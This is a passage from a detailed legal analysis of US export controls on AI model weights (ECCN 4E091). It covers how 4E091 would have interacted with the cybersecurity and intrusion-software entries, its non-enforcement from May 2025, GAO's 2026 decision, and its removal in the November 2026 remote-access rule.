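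*The Gulf subsidiary.* The provider would have had to ask what the customer planned to do with the weights. If the subsidiary wanted to send them to its parent, someone would have had to apply for a license, and BIS would have presumed denial. The subsidiary could instead have kept the weights in the United States and let the parent use the model through an API. It is less clear whether the subsidiary would have needed a license to share the weights with its own foreign engineers. The waiver covered employees of companies with headquarters "or" an ultimate parent in a listed destination, and the subsidiary arguably has its headquarters in the United States. The preamble does not resolve this.

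The provider's status might matter too. Wiley Rein expected the largest American cloud companies to be the first to get worldwide validated status for their data centers. A provider with that status would need BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model, even in the United States, for an entity headquartered outside the listed destinations. The guideline mentions the customer's headquarters but not its ultimate parent, so the provider could probably still accept the Gulf company's American subsidiary as a customer.

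## How 4E091 would have worked beside the cybersecurity entries

Since March 2022 the control list has included the cybersecurity entries, a group of ECCNs for tools and know-how used to break into computers and for systems that search internet traffic on a national scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept them when it created 4E091 in January 2025. The 4E091 entry lists "N/A" under related controls, so exporters would have had to work out for themselves how it fitted with the cybersecurity entries.

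The cybersecurity entries apply to items based on what they were designed to do, while 4E091 applied based on the amount of computing used to train a model, regardless of its intended use. Some models would have met only one of these tests, and a few would have met both.

### What the entries cover

BIS published the text in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021).

| Entry | What it covers |
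|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components for generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes |
| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using 4A005 and 4D004 items, among other computer items |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software |
| 5A001.j | Systems for surveillance of internet traffic on a carrier's network |

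Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "intrusion software". It is software that someone has specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change system or user data
- change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside

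The definition of "intrusion software" excludes debuggers, reverse engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment. A typical web browser exploit meets the definition because it gets around the browser's defenses and makes the browser run the attacker's code.

The cybersecurity entries cover the tools around intrusion software but not the software itself, so a single exploit is not a 4D004 item. 4D004 does cover a program built to generate exploits and the console an operator uses to control infected machines. Detailed instructions for writing an exploit can fall under 4E001.c.

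"Specially designed" is also a defined term. Broadly, software is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function in the entry. The definition then excludes some items, including software developed as a general-purpose product. The entries add the words "or modified", so changing an ordinary program for one of the listed purposes can bring it under control.

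The surveillance entry, 5A001.j, covers only systems that analyze traffic on a carrier-class network, such as a national backbone, extract messages or other content, and index the results. The systems must also be designed to search by "hard selectors", meaning details such as a name or phone number, and to map the contacts of a person or group. Systems designed for marketing or for managing network quality are exempt. A language model does none of this alone, but a company could build one into a system that does.

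### Eight years of argument over hacking tools

The cybersecurity entries began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export control lists. Its members added intrusion tools in 2013. BIS proposed a US version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the entries covered far more than BIS intended and would burden legitimate security work. Many also warned that controlling technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing an exploit, and the company that has to fix the flaw may be in another country.

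The US government dropped the proposal and renegotiated the text with the other members. The version they agreed on in December 2017 made three main changes:

- The members used the term "command and control" to aim the entries more precisely at tools that people can use maliciously.
- They exempted ordinary software updates that the owner of the system has authorized.
- They excluded vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology entries.

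"Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, so that they can resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for handling it. Both carve-outs apply only to technology under 4E001.a and 4E001.c. Under these entries, a consultant needs no license to send a German bank a written analysis of the exploit attackers used against it. The consultant's command software remains a 4D004 item even if the bank needs it for the same emergency.

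BIS adopted the revised text in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. Some commenters still found the carve-outs too narrow, noting that researchers share exploit information for general defense, before any particular incident. BIS replied in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022) that many of the activities they mentioned, such as describing attackers' techniques or naming vulnerable products, were outside the control anyway. It left the definitions unchanged and promised guidance.

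BIS expected little paperwork. It estimated that 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for a license exception and 50 would need a license. Another 120 shipments under older entries it had amended would need one. At 29.6 minutes per application and $30 an hour, the 170 applications would cost $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though BIS noted that nobody had supplied data for a better one. The figure covers only the time spent on the form, not the legal work of determining whether a company needs to file it.

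BIS put no comparable carve-out for people who defend networks into 4E091.

### License Exception ACE

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explained that items controlled under the list's "NS Column 1" need a license for every country except Canada unless an exception applies. That column covers 4A005, 4D004 and the 4E001 technology. The surveillance entry uses NS Column 2, which exempts most close allies.

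BIS avoided a flood of applications by creating License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets companies send cybersecurity items to most of the world, with four limits:

1. No exports to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, a few countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.
2. No exports to government end users of any country in Country Group D, which lists countries of concern for reasons that include nuclear, chemical and missile proliferation. The term covers anyone acting on a government's behalf.
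3. No exports to other end users in D:1 or D:5, which include China and Russia. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can still receive intrusion tools, though not surveillance systems. Vulnerability disclosure and incident response are exempt from this limit too.
4. No exports if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or systems without the owner's permission.

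Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing platform, classified under 4D004, that customers use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses.

| Buyer | Does ACE apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A private security company in Israel | Yes | Israel is in D:2 to D:4, and the limit on private buyers covers only D:1 and D:5 |
| The Israeli defense ministry | No | a government end user in Country Group D |
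| Israel's national incident response team | For incidents, vulnerability disclosure and related investigations | an exemption for a few friendly countries in Country Group D |
| A software company in Beijing | Generally no | a private buyer in D:1 and D:5 |
| A state-owned bank in Beijing | Apparently yes | banks get favorable treatment, and the definition of a government end user leaves them out |
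| A German police force that plans to hack suspects' phones | No | the owners of the phones have not given permission |

The result for the state-owned bank follows from a change BIS made in 2022 to stop the two definitions overlapping. Other rules, such as the Entity List, could still block the sale. The limit on use is broad. Even though Germany is a close ally, the sale to its police would need a license because the exception depends on the phone owner's permission.

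One commenter warned that the limit on people acting for governments would discourage work with foreign researchers, because a company would have to check a researcher's affiliations before talking to them. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do this but kept the limit.

### Design against compute

| | Cybersecurity entries | 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the purpose for which someone designed or modified the item, or the subject of the technology | 10^26 or more training operations, with an exclusion for weaker closed models |
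| Reason for control | national security and anti-terrorism | regional stability and anti-terrorism |
| Countries | every country except Canada, fewer for 5A001.j | every country |
| License exception | ACE | AIA |
| Incident response and vulnerability disclosure | excluded for technology | no exclusion |
| Published items | not subject to the EAR | not subject to the EAR |
| Foreign reach | US items, foreign items with enough US content, and certain foreign products of US technology going to a limited set of countries | all of these, plus weights trained abroad on listed US-controlled hardware, going anywhere |

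A control based on design excludes most ordinary software, such as compilers, even though a compiler can help someone write an exploit. But defenders and attackers often use the same tools, so a tool's intended purpose is a poor guide to what a buyer will do with it. BIS addressed this by limiting end users and end uses in License Exception ACE.

A model's purpose is also harder to prove than the number of operations used to train it. A developer that trains a model to write exploits can describe it as a coding assistant or a tool for testing patches, so an investigator would have to look at the training data, internal documents and marketing.

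The compute test had the opposite fault, because it ignored what the training was for. Neither test measured what a model could do. A regulator worried about hacking would have wanted to know how often the model succeeds in attacking realistic targets, but an exporter could have complied with both sets of rules without finding this out.

License Exception AIA also had no equivalent of the fourth limit in ACE. Its conditions concerned the recipient's headquarters, location and data center security. The exception alone would have let a laboratory send weights to a company in Germany that had announced plans to use them to break into computers, although other laws would very likely have stopped the transfer. An honest Israeli security company could have bought a 4D004 platform under ACE, but it would have needed a license to receive 4E091 weights, and BIS would have presumed denial.

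The two controls also had different rules for staff. ACE allows a company in the United States to share cybersecurity technology with most foreign nationals, including an intern from China, unless the person acts for a government that the exception restricts. The waiver for weights covered only permanent regular employees.

### When more than one entry applies

An exporter first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR, which usually exclude published software and technology. It then checks the State Department's munitions list, which still covers certain hardware and software specially designed for intelligence purposes, before checking the Commerce list.

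BIS wrote rules for some of the overlaps there. A product that also meets an entry for "surreptitious listening" (secretly intercepting communications) stays under that entry because its control is worldwide. BIS explained in the October 2021 Federal Register notice that when several controls fit an item, the one with the most restrictive licensing requirements applies.

If a 4A005 or 4D004 product also contains certain encryption or code-breaking functions, the encryption entry applies instead, as long as those functions remain present and usable. This probably affects many products, since command software usually encrypts its traffic to avoid detection. The rule does not cover technology or elements of source code that carry out intrusion functions.

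Under the encryption rule, an exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool, moved it to an encryption entry and exported it under License Exception ENC, the exception for encryption products, which lacked ACE's bar on unauthorized use. In 2022, BIS therefore copied the bar into ENC for penetration tools, code-breaking items and automated vulnerability tools. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, described the change as closing a potential loophole.

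4E091 had no note of this kind. If a shipment contained two items, such as a file of weights and a command program, the exporter would have had to classify each one and find permission for each. The difficult case is a single file that fits two entries, such as the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and then trained further to write exploits. 4E091 would have prevailed under the reasoning BIS used for surreptitious listening, because its requirement was worldwide. But BIS wrote that reasoning for a different overlap, so a careful exporter would have met the conditions of both entries.

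A license exception for one entry does not remove a license requirement under another. License Exception ACE covers only a fixed list of "cybersecurity items", which never included 4E091. BIS also limited the exceptions available for weights going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 or Macau, and ACE was not one of those allowed.

License Exception AIA covered 4E091 weights and various software and technology connected with advanced chips, but not 4D004 software or 4E001.c technology. A German company that wanted weights and a command platform would have needed AIA for the weights and ACE for the platform. A Canadian company would also have needed AIA for the weights but, in most cases, no license or license exception for the platform.

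### Intrusion systems with advanced chips

4E091 and the cybersecurity entries were directly linked in one place, 4A005.z, which covers intrusion systems that contain advanced AI chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights covered models trained abroad on hardware in any of nine entries, including 4A005.z.

This would rarely have mattered. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model on equipment built for breaking into phones, and the hardware of a laboratory with tens of thousands of advanced chips would have fallen under one of the other eight entries anyway. BIS used the same nine hardware entries in its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so it probably copied the whole list from there.

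4A005.z.1, which covered intrusion systems with the stronger grade of chips, was eligible for License Exception AIA. The buyer had to certify several things, including that it would avoid uses prohibited by part 744 of the EAR, but the certificate did not mention unauthorized access to computers. On paper, adding powerful chips to an intrusion system could therefore have let an exporter avoid ACE's bar on unauthorized use, much as adding encryption once did. The exception was open only to companies in the listed destinations, which limited how far anyone could have exploited this.

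### Five items

BIS published FAQs on the cybersecurity rule on 12 November 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. That was a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the law firms' summaries from 2021 and 2022 also date from before anyone had much reason to ask about exploit-writing models. The answers below therefore rest mainly on the text of the entries, which BIS could have read differently. "Controlled weights" are weights that 4E091 covered.

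| Item | 4E091 | Cybersecurity entries | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general closed model above 10^26 operations that writes exploits well | Yes | Probably none | Fairly clear |
| A closed model of 5 × 10^25 operations, trained further to write exploits | No | Probably 4D004 or 4E001.c | Unsettled |
| Controlled weights sold with delivery and command software | Yes, for the weights | 4D004 or an encryption entry, for the software | Clear if the parts are separate |
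| The same weights, published | No | None for the weights | Clear |
| Controlled weights sent to an incident-response team in Germany | Yes | No help from the carve-outs or ACE | Clear |

The developer trained the general model to do many things, and it writes exploits well largely because it writes code well. 4D004 probably doesn't cover it, because that entry requires someone to have designed or modified software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software. The release for general-purpose products also seems to fit. Someone could argue that the weights are technology for developing intrusion software under 4E001.c, but that reading would also cover a good textbook on operating systems. Only 4E091 would have applied, unless the model fell under the exclusion for weaker closed models.

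A model's answers could also be controlled under 4E001.c. If a customer in Warsaw asks a model in California for detailed instructions on building a new exploit, the reply leaves the United States and could be 4E001.c technology. ACE would normally cover a private customer in Poland, but it would not cover a software company in China unless the exchange was part of vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Neither the 2021 rule nor the 2022 rule addresses whether the developer or the customer would be the exporter. An explanation of how to build an exploit may also need a license even though the finished exploit, as intrusion software, is not on the list.

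The smaller model trained to write exploits is at half the compute threshold. Further training of the size described earlier, 2.4 × 10^21 operations, would add about 0.005% to its total, so 4E091 would not apply. The cybersecurity entries fit much better, because the developer has modified the model for a listed purpose, the "generation" of intrusion software.

The entries separate software from technology, and weights don't fit clearly into either category. If they count as software, the exploit-writing model falls under 4D004. If they count as technology, as BIS's choice of letter for 4E091 suggests, 4E001.c is the better fit. A developer could also make the weaker argument that weights are neither, since BIS would not have needed a new entry if the old ones already covered them. But BIS created 4E091 for general models, which the old entries did not describe, so the need for it doesn't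 show that those entries exclude a model built for hacking.

Whether the model was classified under 4D004 or 4E001.c would often make no practical difference. Both entries require a license for every country except Canada, and ACE is available for both on nearly the same terms. Under either entry, a penetration tester in Germany could receive the model through ACE, and a software company in Beijing generally could not. The classification matters more when the recipient is a foreign engineer in the United States, because of the deemed export rule, and when a carve-out might apply, because the carve-outs cover only technology.

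The bigger dispute could be over the model's purpose. The developer might say that it trained the model to find flaws so that customers can repair them. That argument would not settle the matter, because the entries have no general exemption for defensive tools, but it would help if the model mostly found flaws and rarely produced working exploits. A company that is unsure could ask BIS for a formal classification, and exporting such a model widely without one would be unwise.

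A company might sell a product in which a 4E091 model writes exploits and a second program delivers them and controls the infected machines. The second program is a 4D004 item, or an encryption item if it contains the relevant encryption. The weights would have kept their own classification, because 4E091 covered model parameters and had no exception for parameters inside a larger product. If the company installed everything on a server, the server might be a 4A005 item, or 4A005.z with advanced chips. It is less clear whether BIS would have treated the weights as part of the server, but it probably would have rejected that reading because it offered an easy way around 4E091.

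For a private Israeli customer, ACE would have covered the software but not the weights. To avoid this problem, the seller could have kept the weights in the United States and had the product call the model through an API. The customer would then have received only the delivery and command software.

Once the company publishes the weights so that anyone can download them and pass them on, neither control applies to them. The delivery and command software stays under its own entry unless the company publishes that too. If a buyer then trains the published model further to write exploits and keeps the result private, the cybersecurity entries may apply to the new version for the reasons given above.

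Suppose the team in Germany is investigating a break-in at a hospital and wants its own copy of a 4E091 model, because the evidence includes patient records that it can't send to an outside company. Among the cybersecurity entries, 4E001 doesn't cover technical information about the attack, and ACE lets an American company send the team intrusion tools for testing the hospital's network.

None of this would have helped with the weights. The carve-out appears in the notes to 4E001, so it did not apply to 4E091, and a complete model is hard to describe as "necessary information" about one incident. A German team could have used License Exception AIA, but few such teams have a data center that meets its security conditions. Without one, the team would have had to wait for a license, which would probably have been reviewed under a presumption of approval, while the attackers might still have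 been inside the hospital's network.

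## Withdrawal: unenforced from May 2025, removed in November 2026

BIS never applied any of these rules to a transfer of weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with 4E091, that it was rescinding the January 2025 rule, but the entry stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Lawyers and reporters have used "rescission" for three different acts, and only the last changed the law.

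| Act | Date | Effect on 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| A press statement that the department was rescinding the rule | 13 May 2025 | None. The entry stayed in the regulations |
| An instruction to BIS officials not to enforce the rule | announced in the same statement | The license requirement remained, but BIS would not pursue violations |
| An amendment of the regulations | 19 November 2026 | BIS removed the entry |

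### The announcement

In the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department "announced a rescission" of the rule. BIS wrote that it "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement rule later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had meanwhile told its enforcement officials not to enforce the existing rule.

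A PDF version of the release, dated 12 May, has "initiated" where the web page has "announced". The PDF wording seems to have come first. The law firm Akin used "initiated" in its client alert of 13 May, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and added a note three days later that BIS had published an updated release. "Initiated" was the more accurate word, and the department relied on it the following year when it had to explain its actions to Congress's auditors.

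Accounts of the release differed on whether the rule had already been rescinded. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department "has rescinded" it. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) told clients that BIS intended to rescind the rule, would publish a notice later and would not enforce the rule in the meantime. Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, noted that BIS had given no timeline for the replacement and no indication of its contents.

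BIS published three guidance documents the same day, all mainly about chips, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

### Whether exporters were still bound

The controls were formally in force from 15 May 2025. Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a license to send 4E091 weights to any country, and a press release cannot amend a regulation. The text was still unchanged when the deadline for the data center security conditions passed on 15 January 2026.

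In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires an agency to send each rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and it gives Congress a fast procedure for striking the rule down. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision dated 12 May 2026.

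GAO considered the two parts of the announcement separately. On the rescission, Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the January 2025 rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process ended. GAO agreed that the rescission was only planned, so there was no completed rescission for Congress to review.

The instruction not to enforce was another matter. GAO held that it met the legal definition of a rule, because an agency had issued a statement that applied to everyone the January 2025 rule covered, looked to the future and carried out a policy. Commerce had two main replies:

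- It argued that the instruction was not a final action, citing a court case about when a company can sue an agency. GAO answered that the case concerned lawsuits and not oversight by Congress, and that the instruction was final in any event, since no draft, comment period or other step was pending.
- It argued that it had only decided how to use its enforcement staff, much as the Justice Department did in 2018 when it adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings. GAO answered that the Justice Department had left people's legal duties as they were, whereas Commerce was suspending a whole set of licensing duties.

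GAO found a closer parallel in a credit union regulator that had used a press statement to end a reporting requirement on overdraft fees. GAO also quoted Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with describing it as an internal staffing decision. GAO's list of the duties suspended by the instruction began with the license requirement for model weights.

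The GAO decision can be cited for and against the view that exporters still had to obey the January 2025 rule. GAO wrote that the rule was still legally in effect, but also that the rights and obligations under it "no longer function in practice". The two statements are consistent only if the first is about the law and the second is about what officials did. A company deciding whether to send a file abroad needed to know about both.

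The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot make Commerce submit a document or bring a case. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, but Congress could have overturned the non-enforcement policy only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house against his veto. BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress when the law firm Pillsbury (2026) wrote about the decision.

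### What lawyers advised, and who could still be penalized

After the GAO decision, Pillsbury advised exporters, particularly those of covered model weights, to keep checking transactions against the rule. It described the choice of whether to comply as a matter of risk, because the requirement still existed but the agency responsible for it had promised not to enforce it.

Some companies had probably already broken the rule as written. Developers with customers around the world often keep copies of their models in foreign data centers, and each copy of a 4E091 model sent abroad after 15 May 2025 needed a license or License Exception AIA. From January 2026 the exception also required the security measures described earlier, which few data centers would have adopted for an unenforced rule.

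The unenforced rule still carried legal risk for two reasons. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, as Pillsbury noted. If a laboratory sent weights to São Paulo on 1 June 2025 without a license, it could face a case until June 2030, during the next president's term. The EAR's General Prohibition 10 also forbids dealing in an item knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. A cloud company that stored the São Paulo copy, or a customer that used it, could also have been liable if it knew of the violation.

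Removing the entry in November 2026 probably did not end liability for earlier exports. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), a case about wartime price controls, the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute people for violating a regulation it had since revoked, because the statute behind the regulation was still in force. ECRA, the statute behind the entry, is also still in force.

A penalty is still very unlikely. A company would argue that it had relied on a public promise by the official in charge, and courts are reluctant to punish people for relying on what the government told them. This argument is weakened because Kessler promised only not to enforce the rule and never said that unlicensed exports were lawful. But a later administration would have to explain why it was penalizing companies for ignoring a rule that, as BIS wrote in the November 2026 rule, "has never been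 enforced".

Companies that dealt in chips had more reason to worry. The October 2023 controls required a license for chips that were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies understood this to mean that Chinese firms could still rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia, and the end of the January 2025 rule seemed to confirm that reading, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. In November 2026 BIS announced that some of these arrangements had been violations and advised the companies involved to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data center deals "contestable". BIS's advice was about chips, but it shows that an agency's silence gives companies little protection.

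### The government's reasons, and whether they fit weights

In its May 2025 release, BIS explained the withdrawal by saying that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The release did not mention model weights.

The innovation objection was mainly about chips, because the rule limited how many an American company could sell in most of the world. The weights control affected far less business. In mid-May 2025, Grok-3 was the only released model that Epoch AI estimated had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its developer could sell access to it through an API anywhere the older rules allowed. The control would have mattered more as more models passed the threshold, especially for developers that wanted to license copies to foreign companies.

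The objection about new compliance duties does apply to the weights provisions. The security conditions were demanding, and laboratories would have had to check the employment status of every foreign engineer who could open the weights file. The chip provisions created much more work overall because many more companies buy and sell chips, but for a single laboratory with a model above the threshold, the weights provisions may well have been more burdensome.

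Under the rule's text, the complaint about second-tier status was stronger for weights than for chips. A Polish or Indian company could obtain chips through quotas and approved data centers, but its application for a copy of 4E091 weights faced a presumption of denial. However, few companies in those countries were asking American laboratories for their weights, while a great many wanted chips. Morrison Foerster mentions protests over the rule from "U.S. partners and allies", which were probably mostly about chips.

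The industry's objections in January 2025 had the same focus. Nvidia's was about chips. The Information Technology Industry Council did not single out weights in its quoted remarks, but it asked for the whole rule to be withdrawn, which would have removed 4E091 too.

In April 2025 seven Republican senators also asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They argued that it would push other countries toward "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or toward building their own technology. Their argument is stronger for model weights than for chips, because China had few advanced chips to spare for export, but anyone could download a Chinese open-weight model for free. A company in Warsaw that could not get its own copy of an American model could use a Chinese one the same day, although in 2025 it would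 have been weaker.

Jenner & Block also said the administration might instead license chips worldwide without tiers, end the exceptions for small orders, target smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia, or negotiate country by country. None of these options dealt with weights. The weights control therefore seems to have been removed because it was part of a chip rule that the administration disliked. There is little sign that officials considered it separately and rejected it.

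### What the rule's defenders replied

The best-known defense of the rule from an AI developer was also about chips. In a comment to BIS published on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic supported keeping the rule and tightening parts of it. It asked BIS to reduce how many chips buyers in the middle group of countries could get without a license, let countries with secure data centers obtain more through agreements with the US government, and spend more on enforcement. Nvidia publicly dismissed Anthropic's accounts of smuggled chips as "tall tales". OpenAI, in proposals to the White House in March 2025, also favored keeping three tiers of countries but wanted more of them in the top tier.

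The companies with the most at stake in 4E091 said little about it, which is somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that the rule required roughly what they were already doing. They kept their best weights private and sold access through APIs, and the rule allowed them to continue. A European company that wanted to buy a copy of the weights would have had more reason to object.

Later criticism of the withdrawal focused on chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement created an opening for shipments to Chinese companies outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce the license requirement for those shipments. Nobody seems to know how many chips were shipped in between. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, criticizes the department for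 replacing the rule with conflicting measures that restrict some sales to Chinese buyers' subsidiaries but allow higher-end chips into China in return for a share of the revenue.

The opening arose partly because the January 2025 rule had rewritten older chip controls. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new text, companies could not be sure how much of the old policy survived, and Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" that lasted until the regulations changed. Model weights did not have this problem because no earlier entry had covered them. The government still restricted some models by other means. In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, it used separate orders to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

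### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Like the rule it replaced, it is an interim final rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. To comply with a recent executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

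The rule removed most of the January 2025 framework but kept two parts on chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight lists what BIS removed.

| Provision | What it did | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | required a license for covered weights | removed |
| Section 734.9(l) | put weights trained abroad on US-controlled hardware under US jurisdiction | removed |
| License Exception AIA | allowed chips and weights to go to companies from listed destinations | removed |
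| License Exception LPP | allowed small orders of chips without a license | removed |
| Data Center Validated End-User Authorization | approved data centers in advance | removed |
| Worldwide license requirement for advanced chips | covered every destination | replaced by controls on particular countries, companies and data centers |
| License Exception ACM | covered certain exports for making advanced chips | kept |
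| Section 734.9(h), worldwide scope | put foreign-made advanced chips under US jurisdiction wherever they went | kept |

The main new control covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has the chips. Centers that were serving them before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempted computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as tools that suggest products in an online shop.

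The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across all the chips involved. The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the limit therefore works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17

That is about 750 of the chips in the earlier examples. At 40% utilization, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which 4E091 began to apply. A Chinese company renting just under the limit could not train a model of that size, so the new control is far stricter than it needs to be to stop the largest training runs. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and notes that the January 2025 rule let companies export more than twice as much as a low-volume order.

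BIS also restored the older license requirements for chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries if the seller reports to BIS. Other provisions tighten the checks on factories that make advanced chips for outside designers.

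WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it control remote access, but the bill has not become law.

### No stated reason and no replacement for weights

In the rule's summary and opening list of changes, BIS gave no specific reason for removing the weights control. It wrote there that it was rescinding the worldwide license requirement "and other regulatory changes", which evidently include 4E091. Its only explanation for the rescission as a whole was that the change formalized the May 2025 announcement. Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster each mention the removal of 4E091 in one line and give no reason.

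In January 2025, BIS argued at length that a leak of advanced weights would be dangerous and irreversible. An agency that reverses itself normally has to explain why, or a court may set the new rule aside. ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from that kind of review, so it would be difficult to force BIS to address its earlier argument.

The new preamble lists many of the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but deals with them by restricting chips. This is reasonable in that someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and BIS wrote that it wanted to limit computing used for "training or running" advanced models. But the limit is much looser for running a model than for training one. A model the size of GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, so one copy fits on about 19 of the 80-gigabyte chips in the example. A Chinese company that rented 750 chips abroad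 could run more than 30 copies of a stolen model that size without triggering the new requirement, and it could run others on chips it already had at home.

One part of the rule, the data center control, does reach models indirectly. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as explaining that it also covers a non-Chinese customer that is training models for a Chinese company or "providing SI models to" one. If a Singaporean firm used a large cluster in Malaysia to run a model for clients in Shanghai, the chips could need a license even though no weights had gone to China. The January 2025 rule had treated such remote use as the acceptable alternative to giving customers a copy of the model.

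Nothing replaced 4E091 for the transactions it was written to control. If BIS had enforced the January 2025 rule, a developer would have needed a license to send a covered model's weights to a Brazilian company in São Paulo, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. A small order of chips could have gone there under License Exception LPP. Since November 2026, the chips have needed a license, and no entry on the control list names the weights.

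## The export law that remained, and the June 2026 orders on Mythos and Fable

Unpublished weights on a server in the United States are subject to the EAR even if no entry specifically covers them. Unless they fit one of the cybersecurity entries, they are EAR99 items, and most transfers need no license. Rules based on the destination, recipient or use can still stop a transfer. In June 2026, when 4E091 was still in the regulations but not enforced, the Commerce Department used other powers to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through a private letter to the company.

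### What each remaining rule requires

| Rule | What it needs before it applies | Reach over an EAR99 weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes (part 746 of the EAR) | a destination such as Cuba or North Korea | nearly everything needs a license |
| Entity List (section 744.11) | a listed party to the transaction | whatever that party's entry says, usually everything subject to the EAR |
| Weapons end uses (sections 744.2 to 744.4) | the exporter knows the item will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles | yes |
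| Military end use (section 744.21) | for China, an item on a special list | none for China |
| Military-intelligence end use (section 744.22) | the exporter knows the item is for military intelligence in one of certain countries | yes |
| Emerging technology (ECRA section 4817) | an interagency process that identifies the technology | depends on the control Commerce chooses |
| Is-informed letter (several sections of part 744) | BIS finds an unacceptable risk and notifies the company | the transactions the letter names |

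Several of these rules depend on what the exporter knows, and under the EAR knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a developer sells a copy of its weights to a software company in Singapore and has no reason to suspect that a Chinese intelligence unit is behind the purchase, the sale breaks none of these rules. If BIS had enforced 4E091, a sale of covered weights would have needed a license whatever the developer knew. The Entity List is easier to apply because an exporter can look up a name, but a newly founded shell company won't be on it.

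For China, the military end-use rule covers only items listed in a supplement to part 744, which does not include EAR99 files. The military-intelligence rule covers every item subject to the EAR, but only when the recipient is an intelligence or reconnaissance branch of the armed forces, or someone supporting one. A Chinese torpedo manufacturer could therefore lawfully receive an EAR99 weights file if it was not on the Entity List or working for military intelligence.

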